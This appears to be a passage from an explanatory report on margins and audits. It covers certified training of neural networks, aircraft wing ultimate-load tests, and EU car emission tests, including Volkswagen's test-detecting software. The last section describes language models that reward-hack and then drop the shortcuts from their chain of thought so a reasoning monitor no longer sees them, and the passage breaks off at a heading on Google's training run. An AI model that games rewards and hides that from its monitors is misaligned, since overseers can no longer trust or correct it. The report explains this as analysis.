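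Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) provide evidence of this limit in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They searched automatically for good settings, running 300 trials for each method and test. For MTL-IBP, the setting with the highest certified accuracy gave the IBP loss a weight of only 0.002 at 2/255 but 0.49 at 8/255. At the larger ε, less regularization meant trading certified accuracy for ordinary accuracy. In two networks at 8/255 with otherwise similar settings, cutting the weight from 0.5 to 0.22 raised ordinary accuracy from 55.03% to 58.82% and lowered certified accuracy from 34.72% to 32.55%.

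Their search also covered training values of ε between one and two times the test value. The table gives the ratio for the setting with the highest certified accuracy. Tiny ImageNet is a harder set of photos in 200 classes.

| Test | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 1.03 | 1.78 | 1.30 |

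No single ratio works for every method. SABR's two largest ratios came with tiny boxes, 3% and 0.2% of the training region. In those cases, training searched for damaging changes well beyond the region that the verifier would check, but added very little of IBP's excess. At 8/255, SABR used no extra ε and the largest boxes the search allowed, half the training region. Extra ε and larger boxes may partly replace each other as sources of margin, although each ratio comes from one search and could be partly luck.

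### How the verifier affects the best margin

A network trained with less margin needs a stronger verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and checked them with CROWN, a fast verifier that leaves many cases unproved. CROWN certified 53.21% of images for the IBP network and 46.29% for the SABR network, which was trained with less margin. The published SABR result for the same settings was 62.84%, obtained with a verifier that can settle every case. No verifier could have certified more than 57.50% for the IBP network, because attacks succeeded on the rest.

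IBP does better than SABR under a weak audit but worse under a strong one. The stronger audit takes longer, especially for SABR's networks. In the main experiments at 2/255, complete verification averaged 52 seconds per image for SABR and 7 for IBP. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than allow ever longer proofs to certify a few more images.

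### Why one setting is not enough for a comparison

Most papers on certified training report one network per method and test, which can mislead because a designer can usually trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. For SABR at 2/255, the original paper reported 79.24% ordinary and 62.84% certified accuracy. The retuned version in CTBENCH had lower ordinary accuracy (77.86%) but higher certified accuracy (63.61%).

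Kaulen and colleagues instead compare *Pareto fronts*. A method's front consists of the settings for which no other setting found is at least as good on both measures and better on one. This changed several conclusions:

- In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP beat SABR on both measures at 2/255. On the new fronts, one SABR network had 80.15% ordinary and 64.44% certified accuracy, and a comparable MTL-IBP network had 79.87% and 64.54%. SABR was generally better for ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP had a slight lead in certified accuracy.
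- CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020 that combines IBP with more accurate bounds, improved from a published 71.52% ordinary and 53.97% certified accuracy at 2/255 to 76.78% and 59.86%. Later methods had been competing against a poorly tuned version.
- At 8/255, a retuned IBP network reached 52.59% and 35.09%, compared with 54.93% and 34.96% for SABR. All four main methods contributed to the combined front, and the older two were the best choice for some levels of ordinary accuracy.

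The advantage of smaller boxes at 2/255 remained after this retuning, so weak baselines alone did not explain it. At 8/255, most of the improvements reported since IBP were small or disappeared. Retraining with different random seeds produced standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, which is larger than many of the differences in certified accuracy at 8/255.

Researchers in this field also commonly tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did so in their main experiments to keep the results comparable with earlier work, then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The new fronts were worse than the old ones for every method at 2/255, and almost always worse at 8/255. Some of the decline may come from having fewer images to train on. The rest is the optimizer's curse, which arises because the researchers selected the original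 settings by their scores on the test images. Each proof is still correct, but the certified accuracy overstates how often a proof would succeed on new images.

### Whether training can game the proof

If the verifier is sound, it proves a property only for networks that have it, however unusual training has made them. Training therefore cannot produce a false certificate by exploiting a weakness in interval bound propagation (IBP). It can still adapt a network to one verifier's methods, and Gowal and colleagues note that such a network may be hard to verify by any other method. They used a near-exact solver to make their comparison fair.

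A network can still satisfy the property without being useful, for example by giving the same answer to every image. Certified accuracy also requires the answer to be correct, so that network would score 10% on ten equally common classes. But a network can gain some stability by ignoring useful detail. On a downscaled version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, Gowal and colleagues certified 6.13% of images at ε = 1/255. Their network's ordinary accuracy was 15.96%, compared with 51.16% for a network with standard training.

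The proofs also apply only to the tested images and images very close to them. In use, a verifier can prove that the classifier's answer for a new image is stable, but not that it is correct, because nobody has supplied the right label. The property also doesn't cover other kinds of change, such as shifts. Moving a white digit on a black background sideways by one pixel can change the pixels at its edges by nearly 1, far more than any ε in these tests. Mao and colleagues found signs that certified training may help with some unfamiliar images, but the certificate does not guarantee this. Training with a larger ε cannot cover the shifted digit, because the requirement becomes impossible to meet at 0.5. A designer who needs the classifier to handle shifts has to include them in the property that the verifier checks.

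## Aircraft wings and the 1.5 factor of safety

An aircraft manufacturer usually tests only one complete airframe to its full required strength, whereas a formal verifier can check thousands of images. Engineers hold the airframe in a rig and bend the wings upward until they carry 1.5 times the largest load expected in service, a multiple called the *factor of safety*. This test corresponds to the audit, and the strength that engineers calculate during design corresponds to the proxy.

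### What the rules require

The *limit load* is the largest load engineers expect the structure to meet in service, and the *ultimate load* is the limit load multiplied by the factor of safety. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety*, whose wording dates from 1970, sets the factor at 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise. Europe uses the same factor. According to SKYbrary's *Ultimate Load*, the structure must, with some exceptions, hold the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

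*QF 32 and the Airbus A380* (Sieker, 2012) gives the limit load for an upward manoeuvre with the flaps retracted as 2.5 times the force of gravity, or 2.5 g. Multiplying by 1.5 gives an ultimate load of 3.75 g. Unlike some vehicle emission tests, the rule has no allowance for measurement error, so a wing that breaks at 1.49 times the limit load has failed.

Because the audit already includes the factor of 1.5, a designer who aims for exactly 1.5 adds no margin before the audit (k = 1). Engineers measure any surplus with the *margin of safety*, which NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines as

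strength / (limit load × factor of safety) − 1

A wing that breaks at 1.6 times limit load has a margin of safety of about 7%, and one that breaks at 1.5 has a margin of zero.

### Where 1.5 came from

*The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, traces how the factor for US aircraft went from a nominal 2.0 in the early 1920s to 1.5. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. It wanted one number because each type of airplane had its own load factors. Airplanes with an implied factor of about 1.5 were also already flying safely. The paper compares 1.5 to the rules of baseball, which also have no single origin.

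The Air Corps adopted the 1.5 factor before it began using the aluminium alloy from which the factor is popularly said to derive. That widely used alloy breaks at about 1.5 times the stress at which it starts to bend permanently. For other materials of the period, the ratio ranged from 1.25 for spruce in compression to 1.85 for one kind of aluminium sheet. Another NASA paper, *Structural Deterministic Safety Factors Selection Criteria and Verification*, calls the usual selection of such factors "conservative and arbitrary".

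The main argument for 1.5 is therefore experience. Airliners very rarely break up in flight, but that record also depends on load estimates, material standards, tests and inspections, so it can't show that 1.5 is better than 1.4 or 1.6.

According to Zipay and colleagues, the factor covers loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thin but within manufacturing tolerance. They insist it does not cover mistakes in the stress analysis, weak material or faulty manufacturing, which engineers have to control separately.

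Loads sometimes exceed the limit. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP fell about 30,000 feet in less than two and a half minutes after an engine lost power. The aircraft survived, although the people on board experienced up to 5 g, which is above even the ultimate load factor of 3.75 g. The stress in a wing also depends on the aircraft's weight and speed. In 1966, a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in a gust far above its design limit.

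### The Airbus A380 test

Airbus tested the A380 airliner to ultimate load in Toulouse in February 2006. The airframe had already carried its limit load, but the wing broke at 1.45 times that load, 3.3% short of the required 1.5, as Associated Press reported in *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006). The wingtip was then 24.3 feet (7.4 metres) above its normal position. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) adds that both wings cracked at the same moment, between the engines.

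Airbus had aimed almost exactly at the requirement. Its head of engineering, Alain Garcia, said that calculations had already shown "no margin at ultimate load", according to a Flight International interview quoted in HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006). He said that after a weight-saving programme the company had "played the game to achieve ultimate load". Airbus engineers had planned to test the wing's remaining strength after the ultimate-load trials, so they evidently expected the wing to pass.

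The calculations had predicted the breaking point to within about 3%, but even an error that small can make a design with no margin fail. Suppose the prediction error has a standard deviation of 3% and averages zero. A wing designed to break at exactly 1.5 then passes half the time. Aiming for 1.54 raises the pass rate to 81%, and aiming for 1.58 raises it to 95%.

Even these figures are optimistic if the wing has several weak points, because it breaks at whichever one fails first. With ten critical places, all designed for exactly 1.5 and with independent errors, the chance that all ten hold is about 1 in 1,000. A 95% pass rate would require aiming for about 1.63 at each place. Saving weight makes several weak points more likely through a form of the optimizer's curse, because engineers remove material wherever they calculate a surplus, and some of those surpluses are errors.

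Airbus fixed the problem by adding strips to some of the *stringers*, the stiffeners that run along the wing. On wings already built, this added 30 kg (16 kg of strips and 14 kg of bolts), according to a Flight International article reposted in the forum thread *A380 modification because of the test results*. Kingsley-Jones, also in Flight International, reported that Airbus was installing an interim version on the production line while it redesigned the components for later wings.

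Airbus did not break a second airframe. A month after the failure, a co-chief executive of its parent company told Flight International that the test "will not be redone". The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved Airbus's approach, which relied on analysis and the strengthened parts. *QF 32 and the Airbus A380* notes that the aircraft met the same certification standards as any other airliner despite failing the physical test.

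There is a reasonable case for accepting this, because once a wing has broken, engineers know where and at what load, and can correct their model. A senior Boeing engineer describes the basis of US certification as "analysis supported by test" in Hoversten's *Then & Now Under Stress*. But strengthening the place that broke doesn't prove that the next-weakest place would have held between 1.45 and 1.5. Airbus could rely on a corrected calculation for the last 3.3% of the required load, whereas a Seldonian algorithm would have to test its new candidate on new data.

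The episode also shows why designing close to the requirement can make sense. The repair added only 30 kg because the test had shown where the wing was too weak. A general margin would have added material everywhere, including places that were already strong enough. Designing close to the requirement works only if any shortfall is small and easy to repair, and if the regulator doesn't insist on another test.

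A wing that can withstand 1.5 times its limit load can still develop cracks over many flights. In 2012, EASA required inspections of the whole A380 fleet for cracks in the wing-rib feet, which are part of the wing's internal structure. Airbus estimated the total cost of modifications at €260 million, according to AIN's *EASA Requires A380 Structural Inspection for Cracking* (2013). In June 2026, EASA ordered urgent checks of the wing structures on some A380s, according to Reuters' *Airbus ordered to inspect some A380 jets over cracks in wings*. Manufacturers run separate fatigue tests to look for this kind of damage. Boeing's *777 Quality Information* describes one that lasted from 1995 to 1997 and used 100 hydraulic actuators to simulate flights.

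### Three Boeing tests

In January 1995, engineers bent the Boeing 777's wings upward by about 25 feet and kept adding load past the requirement until the wings broke. Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995* gives the breaking point as 154% of the maximum expected load. The wings therefore had a 54% margin where the audit required 50%, which corresponds to k = 54/50 = 1.08. Aviation Week reported that the wings broke at the forecast load, so Boeing seems to have designed in the small surplus.

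| Aircraft | Year of test | Highest load reached (limit load = 1) | Result | Margin of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 | 1995 | 1.54 | passed, then wings broke | 2.7% |
| Airbus A380 | 2006 | 1.45 | wings broke | −3.3% |
| Boeing 787 | 2010 | 1.50 | passed, test stopped | at least 0 |
| Boeing 777X | 2019 | 1.48 | fuselage broke | −1.3% |

The Columbian's *Boeing 777X's fuselage tears open in test* describes the two later tests. Boeing stopped the 787 test at a factor of 1.5, so the test did not show how much surplus strength the wing had. Breaking a composite wing can release harmful fibres into the air.

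The 777X's wings had risen more than 28 feet when the underside of the fuselage buckled just behind them. In normal flight, they rise about 9 feet at most. Boeing had also pressurized the cabin beyond normal levels, which this test doesn't usually require. The newspaper expected regulators to accept local reinforcement and analysis instead of another test. In November 2026, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* reported that certification was heading for another delay.

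The three measured breaking points all lie within 4% of the requirement, which is evidence that manufacturers avoid large surpluses. Two of the four airframes failed, roughly as expected if designers aim very close to the requirement. This is weaker evidence, because four well-known tests are too few to estimate a pass rate and failures attract more attention than successes.

### What extra strength costs

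Extra structural weight uses fuel or takes the place of passengers and cargo on every flight. Zipay and colleagues estimate this weight from a study of aluminium airplanes built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight rose roughly with the factor of safety to the power 0.604. By this formula, raising the factor by 10% adds about 6% to the structural weight. Aiming for 1.58 instead of 1.5, as in the 95% pass-rate example, would add about 3%.

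They also give a simple way to estimate the risk, assuming that loads follow a normal distribution and that the structure is exactly as strong as the rule requires. The table applies this method with the average load treated as zero and the limit load three standard deviations above it.

| Factor of safety | Structural weight compared with 1.5 | Chance that a load exceeds the strength |
|---|---|---|
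| 1.5 | – | 3.4 in a million |
| 1.4 | 4% lower | 13 in a million |
| 1.25 | 10.5% lower | 88 in a million |

Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves 4% of the weight and makes an overload about four times as likely. Lowering it to 1.25 saves 10.5% and makes an overload 26 times as likely. The exact risks depend heavily on the assumed distribution, so the comparison is more useful than the individual numbers.

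NASA's usual factor for metal spacecraft structures is 1.4. It originated in a study for the booster of the X-20, a planned military spaceplane, and NASA later adopted it more widely to save weight. To compensate, engineers reduced the chance of exceeding the limit load, for example by updating flight software on launch day to control loads during ascent and by restricting manoeuvres during re-entry. Better control of the loads can therefore replace some of the structural margin.

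### How much a test adds to a cautious design

The simple risk estimate assumes that engineers know the structure's strength exactly. Acar, Kale and Haftka, in *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, allow for calculation errors and variation in materials, loads and dimensions. In their model of a representative structure, the factor of 1.5 alone gives a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Adding conservative material values and a certification test may lower it to about 1 in 10 million.

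Conservative material values are strengths that nearly all samples of a material exceed. A wing designed with them will usually be stronger than calculated, even before the designer applies the factor of 1.5.

*Structural Safety Measures for Airplanes* (Acar, Kale and colleagues, 2006) puts the actual rate of structural failure even lower, at about 1 in 100 million per flight segment. The difference may come from cautious load estimates and from backup parts that can carry the load if another part breaks. Probabilities this small also depend on hard-to-check assumptions about very rare events.

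Acar and colleagues found that certification tests help most when safety factors are low and most of the uncertainty comes from systematic errors. A mistake in the stress calculation affects every aircraft of that type, so breaking one airframe can reveal it, but that test will not reveal a weak sheet of metal in another aircraft.

A made-up example shows why a cautious design makes the test less useful. Suppose the calculation is correct for 90% of designs, which break at 1.5 as calculated. In the other 10%, a mistake causes the wing to break at 1.2. Over an aircraft's life, the chance of meeting a load above 1.2 is 1 in 100, above 1.5 is 1 in 10,000, and above 1.875 is 1 in 10 million. If a wing fails the test, the manufacturer strengthens it to 1.5.

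Now suppose that conservative material values make every wing 25% stronger than calculated. The correct designs break at 1.875 and the mistaken ones at 1.5, so both pass.

| Material values | Failures per million aircraft without a test | Failures per million aircraft with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,090 | 100 |
| Conservative | 10 | 10 |

The test removes over 90% of the failures when the design uses ordinary values, but none when it uses conservative values, because the extra strength hides the mistake. The conservative design is still much safer overall, but its manufacturer never learns that the calculation was wrong and may repeat the mistake in a design with less extra strength. Testing up to 1.875 would reveal the mistake. A margin can therefore raise the pass rate while making the audit less informative, so manufacturers learn more if they keep loading the structure until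 it breaks, as Boeing did with the 777.

Zipay and colleagues object to treating the factor of safety as protection against such mistakes. But the same extra strength has to cover both unexpected gusts and errors in the calculation. A wing that is 10% weaker than calculated has less strength left for a gust, whatever the engineers intended the factor to cover.

### Margins that multiply

Several teams work on the same structure, and each may add its own margin. The European space-standards organization ECSS (2019) defines one factor for uncertainty in the project, another for the accuracy of mathematical models and, for launch vehicles, a third for the project's margin policy. These are separate from the factor of safety. According to Vibrationdata's *NASA-STD-5002B*, NASA also keeps its allowances for uncertain loads separate, and engineers may reduce them, with approval, as their models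 improve.

Suppose the loads team adds 10% to its estimate, the modelling team adds another 10%, and the project manager adds 10% for future changes. The structure then has to carry

1.10 × 1.10 × 1.10 × 1.5 = 2.0

times the original limit load. Three modest additions have raised the effective factor from 1.5 to 2.0, and by the formula for aluminium airplanes they add about 19% to the structural weight. Nobody decided that the structure needed a factor of 2.0.

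If the three errors are independent, using an ellipsoidal uncertainty set, as in robust optimization, would reduce the combined allowance from 33% to 17% and the effective factor of safety to 1.76. But if all three teams rely on the same mistaken flight data, the full 33% may be necessary. So the teams need to know what each margin covers before they can safely reduce the total.

Zipay and colleagues recommend against arbitrary uncertainty factors because these factors add weight early in a project that is almost impossible to remove later. The Apollo programme budgeted $10,000 for each pound of weight it removed, and the Space Shuttle programme budgeted $50,000. Zipay and colleagues prefer to reconsider the load estimates, tighten manufacturing tolerances or select stronger samples of a material, without changing the factor of safety.

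### Paying for a margin instead of a test

Spacecraft designers sometimes use a larger factor because they don't plan to test a part to its full strength. NASA normally requires analysis and a strength test, and its minimum factors for metal structures depend on which hardware engineers test:

| Hardware tested | Design factor against breaking | Design factor against permanent bending | Test load (limit load = 1) |
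|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| The hardware that will fly | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.2 |

Engineers can't risk damaging hardware that they intend to fly, so they test it to a lower load, 1.2 times the limit load. They design it not to bend permanently below 1.25 times the limit load, which leaves a 4% margin over the test load. The test doesn't directly verify that the structure would hold 1.4 times the limit load.

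NASA may accept analysis without a strength test, but only for metal structures. Such projects generally need larger factors of safety, though the standard sets no fixed number. Under the standard, a larger factor alone does not justify skipping the test. The project also needs a convincing reason, such as a simple structure with well-understood loads or a close resemblance to a structure that has already passed a test.

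Other organizations do give numbers. Sandia National Laboratories' *Mechanical Specification* sets the factor for metal at 1.5 with testing and 2.0 without, so skipping the test doubles the allowance above limit load from 50% to 100%. A Seldonian algorithm happens to double its error bar too, but it still has to run its test. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center recommends 2.6 for untested structures, and the Skylab space station's untested launch shroud had a factor of 3.0. By the aluminium-airplane formula, raising the factor from 1.4 to 2.0 would make a structure about 24% heavier, so skipping a test can add a lot of weight to a large part.

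Zipay and colleagues found that engineers had begun to treat a safety factor of 2.0 as a general justification for not testing. The factor came from particular cases, including modifications to military payloads that had already passed a full strength test, and gradually became an unofficial rule. If engineers misunderstand how loads travel through a structure and one bracket carries three times the expected load, it will fail even with a factor of 2.0. NASA's later Constellation programme therefore stated in its requirements that no "analysis-only" factor could remove the need for structural testing, and that engineers had to decide each case separately.

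## Vehicle emission tests and manufacturers' margins

European Union law limits a new diesel car to 80 milligrams per kilometre of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. The manufacturer decides how far below that limit to design the car. Cars of the same model differ slightly, and so do repeated measurements of one car, so a manufacturer that aims for exactly 80 will fail many tests.

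Suppose the limit is 80 mg/km, individual cars vary around the model's average with a standard deviation of 6 mg/km, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 8 mg/km. Readings then have a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10 mg/km. If engineers calibrate the engine for an average of 80 mg/km, half the tests fail. A 95% pass rate requires an average of about 64 mg/km. The manufacturer has to pay for that 16 mg/km margin, for example by fitting a larger catalyst.

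Public evidence of such margins is indirect. T&E (2019), a clean-transport campaign group, pointed out that by carmakers' own data, the vast majority of new cars already met the 80 mg/km limit, although the rules for road tests allowed more. The group was arguing for stricter rules, so it had a reason to stress this. Manufacturers can also publicly commit to a margin by certifying a maximum on-road value below the legal limit, according to DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the European rules. Inspectors later check cars against that lower value, with an allowance for measurement error.

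### Who bears the risk of a measurement error

If an inspector accepts every reading up to the legal limit, a car whose true emissions are exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of passing. JCGM (2012), a joint committee of international measurement organizations, calls this rule "simple acceptance", or "shared risk" because the producer and the customer both bear the consequences of wrong decisions.

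The inspector can instead move the cutoff away from the legal limit, leaving a gap called a *guard band*. If the cutoff is stricter than the limit by two standard deviations of measurement error, the chance that an accepted item breaks the limit is at most 2.3%. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) describes such a guard band as a safety factor built into the decision. The cutoff can also be looser than the limit, which makes sense when a false accusation would be serious. Anti-doping laboratories add 1.645 standard deviations to the permitted level of a substance before they report a violation. Police similarly need to be confident that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket.

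The table applies the three rules to the example, with a guard band of 16 mg/km.

| Rule | Highest reading accepted | Chance that a car emitting exactly 80 passes | Average needed for a 95% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened limit | 64 | 2.3% | 48 |
| Simple acceptance | 80 | 50% | 64 |
| Loosened limit | 96 | 97.7% | 80 |

Under the tightened limit, the manufacturer bears the risk and has to build a much cleaner engine. The loosened limit shifts the risk to the public, because the manufacturer can aim for an average of exactly 80, the legal limit, and pass 95% of the time while half its cars exceed it. A Seldonian safety test uses a tightened limit.

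Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other. More accurate instruments can reduce both.

### Europe's conformity factors

In 2017 the EU added a binding road test to the laboratory test for NOx. A car drives in ordinary traffic for about two hours with portable instruments attached to its exhaust. These instruments are less accurate than a laboratory's, so the European Commission loosened the limit by multiplying it by a *conformity factor*.

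| Start date for new models | Conformity factor | Highest reading allowed (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020, original plan | 1.5 | 120 |
| January 2020, after revision | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 |

The first factor was much larger than measurement error could justify. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) justifies the factor of 2.1 as a way to let manufacturers "gradually adapt". Only the later factors were meant to cover measurement error alone. The planned factor of 1.5 allowed 40 mg/km for that error, less than half of the extra 88 mg/km that the first factor allowed.

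*Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty* (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018) explains how the Commission's researchers estimated the error. A 2015 assessment put it at 30%, with 10 points from instrument accuracy and 20 from drift, a shift in the analyser's zero point during the drive. The Commission allowed 50% to cover larger engines and less favourable drift.

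A 2017 review estimated the errors other than drift at about 10 mg/km. Drift added another 10 if it built up steadily during the test, and up to 25 if it appeared in full at the start. The total was between 24% and 43% of the limit, and the Commission adopted the higher figure.

The researchers added the largest permitted drift to the other errors so that measurement error would not make a compliant car fail. In 384 checks, the average drift was less than a tenth of the permitted maximum. Giechaskiel and colleagues note that if drift is random, the usual formula for combining independent errors applies. With a drift of 25 mg/km, that would give about √(10² + 25²) = 27 mg/km, or 34% of the limit instead of 43%.

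Overestimating measurement error lets manufacturers exceed the legal limit and still pass. In the example, where readings have a standard deviation of 10 mg/km, a manufacturer could pass 95% of tests with average emissions of about 104 mg/km under a factor of 1.5, but the average would have to be about 72 mg/km under a factor of 1.10.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued over the factors, and in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no authority to relax the limit in this way. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2022, but only because the rules did not directly concern the cities (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022). It did not decide whether the factors were justified. While the case continued, the European Parliament wanted to abolish the factors by September 2022, and the Council,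 which represents national governments, wanted to keep them until the instruments improved.

The instruments improved. A review of more than 550 tests supported lowering the allowance from 43% to 23%, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*. The Commission later cut it to 10%. *Euro 6e* (Dornoff, 2022) notes that the Commission also renamed the factor a "margin" for the portable instruments to make its purpose clearer.

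### Volkswagen's software

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, hired West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on Californian roads with portable instruments. One car also covered nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. The researchers also tested two of the cars on rollers in the California regulator's laboratory. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes the study's design.

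On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). These results led US regulators to investigate, and on September 18, 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the cars' software detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

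A stricter laboratory limit would not have helped. Suppose the limit is 1, and a car emits 0.9 when its software detects a test and 20 otherwise. If the regulator halves the limit, the engineers can adjust the test settings until the car emits 0.45 and leave the normal settings alone, so the car passes and still emits 20 on the road. The same is true at any inflation factor k. A larger k also doesn't help with the spam filter that recognizes the archive header, or with a language model that satisfies a penalty on shortcuts by no longer mentioning the shortcuts it takes.

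A laboratory margin can help if a car behaves the same way everywhere and the only problem is that the test is too gentle. If a car always emits four times as much on the road as in the laboratory, cutting the laboratory limit to a quarter of its original value brings the car's road emissions down to that original value.

European diesel cars fell between these two cases. The NOx limit dropped from 500 mg/km under the Euro 3 standard to 180 under Euro 5 and 80 under Euro 6. Giechaskiel and colleagues report that road emissions were about twice as high as laboratory emissions for Euro 3 cars and three to four times as high for Euro 5 cars. Early Euro 6 cars typically emitted three to seven times the limit on the road. If the Euro 3 cars only just met their limit in the laboratory, road emissions fell from about 1,000 mg/km to between 240 and 560, a drop of 44% to 76%, while the limit fell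 by 84%. The researchers attribute the high road emissions to both an unrepresentative laboratory test and illegal software. Some of that software detected the test, and some weakened the emissions controls at temperatures outside the test's range.

The West Virginia measurements also show that an audit can be useful without being very precise. Even an instrument that read 50% too high wouldn't account for readings of five to 35 times the limit. The laboratory had better instruments, but the cars behaved differently there than on the road.

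### Declaring too much carbon dioxide

Carmakers normally benefit from low official figures for carbon dioxide (CO2), because the EU limits the average emissions of the new cars each company sells. In 2018, however, they briefly had a reason to want high figures. The EU was replacing its old laboratory test with a more realistic one, the WLTP, and the Commission had proposed that average emissions fall by 15% between 2021 and 2025. Because the proposal didn't fix the 2025 target in grams, higher official emissions in 2021 would give a company an easier target.

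A carmaker declares an official CO2 value for each type of car, and an approval authority compares it with a supervised measurement. BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels* reports that the Commission's researchers examined 114 sets of results and found that the declared values averaged 4.5% above the measured ones. Under the old test, declared values had typically been about 4% below.

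There was also some evidence that carmakers had set up their test cars to emit more in the new test and less in the old one. T&E lists methods such as starting with a depleted battery so that the engine had to recharge it.

T&E's *Documents reveal* gives the example of a car that should measure 100 g/km. The test set-up adds 5%, and the inflated declaration adds another 4.5%, so the official value is about 110 g/km. The table shows how this affects a 15% reduction target.

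| Baseline | Official 2021 value (g/km) | 2025 target (g/km) | Real reduction required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100 | 85 | 15% |
| Inflated declaration | 104.5 | 89 | 11% |
| Inflated declaration and test set-up | 110 | 93 | 7% |

Müller (2018), in *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets*, reported for AFP that manufacturers denied any trickery. An honest company might well declare a value 4.5% above its measurement, since some cars leave the factory with slightly higher emissions than the one tested. A regulator looking at one car could not tell this caution from an attempt to raise the baseline. The stronger evidence of such an attempt is that carmakers switched from understating emissions to overstating them when their incentives changed, even though production variation gave them a reason for caution under both tests.

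In this case the margin itself was a way to game the rules. Each declaration looked cautious, but together they would have weakened the 2025 and 2030 targets, and larger margins would have weakened them further.

The EU's 2019 regulation on CO2 from cars dealt with the inflated declarations by calculating the baseline from measured values. Using measured values would not have corrected a measurement taken with a depleted battery, so regulators also had to control how companies prepared their test cars. A later European Commission report notes that the regulation also requires national authorities to check official CO2 values by testing cars already in use.

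### Checking cars on the road

Road tests make software like Volkswagen's much less useful, because a car can't easily tell a test drive from an ordinary one. DieselNet credits road tests with greatly improving diesel cars' compliance with the NOx limit. Since 2019, regulators have also required road tests of cars already in use, up to an age of five years or 100,000 km. Independent groups can now run these tests, and Dornoff notes that a failure they find has the same consequences as one found by the authority that approved the car.

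Software could still respond to the conditions that make a test valid. The rules limit temperature, altitude and driving style, partly so that testers can't make a car pass or fail by driving in an extreme way. Manufacturers may also briefly weaken emissions controls to protect the engine from sudden damage. Newer car models have to signal when they do this, but Dornoff points out that the rules don't require them to record how long it lasts.

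The EU now collects CO2 data from ordinary driving. Since 2021, new cars have had to include a fuel-consumption monitor, and the European Environment Agency compares the readings with the official values. Its latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans.

*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) analysed about 8 million cars from 2021 to 2023. Monitor data showed that cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, emitted 18% more than their official values in 2021 and 19% more in 2023. Under the old test, the gap grew from 4% in 2001 to about 37% in 2016, according to drivers' own fuel records. Similar records for the new test put the gap at only 11% to 12%, so the improvement since 2016 is probably larger than the monitor data suggest.

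The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which can run on either a charged battery or fuel. Their emissions on the road were 265% above the official values in 2021 and 401% above in 2023. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that 2024 models averaged 145 g/km on the road, compared with 24 g/km in official tests. Conventional cars averaged 169 g/km on the road, so the plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less.

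Most of this gap comes from a formula that overestimates how much people drive on battery power. The EU is correcting the formula in two steps, in 2025 and 2027. Dornoff calculated that the official emissions of a BMW with a battery range of about 70 km rise from 45 g/km to 96 and then to 122, although the car is unchanged. In September 2026, carmakers were lobbying to cancel the 2027 step.

These errors affect whether the EU meets its climate goals. Díaz and colleagues estimate that official average emissions for all new cars fell by 28% from 2018 to 2023, while real emissions fell by only 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, the declines were 16% and 1%.

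The Commission also has to assess a mechanism that would tighten a manufacturer's requirements if its gap grew. Suppose a company's target is 95 g/km and its gap grows from 18% to 25%. Multiplying the target by 1.18/1.25 lowers it to about 90 g/km, which keeps permitted on-road emissions at 112 g/km. Unlike a fixed laboratory margin, this adjustment would grow whenever the official test became less representative. The mechanism would depend on accurate monitors, which manufacturers build themselves but have to show are accurate when a car is approved.

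## A penalty on a language model's visible shortcuts

Many language models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers read this text for signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a model might write a program that handles only the cases its tests check. Models often mention such shortcuts, so developers can use the reasoning as an audit. But if training also penalizes shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning, the same text becomes the proxy, and a model can avoid the penalty by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning while still using it.

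### Google's training run

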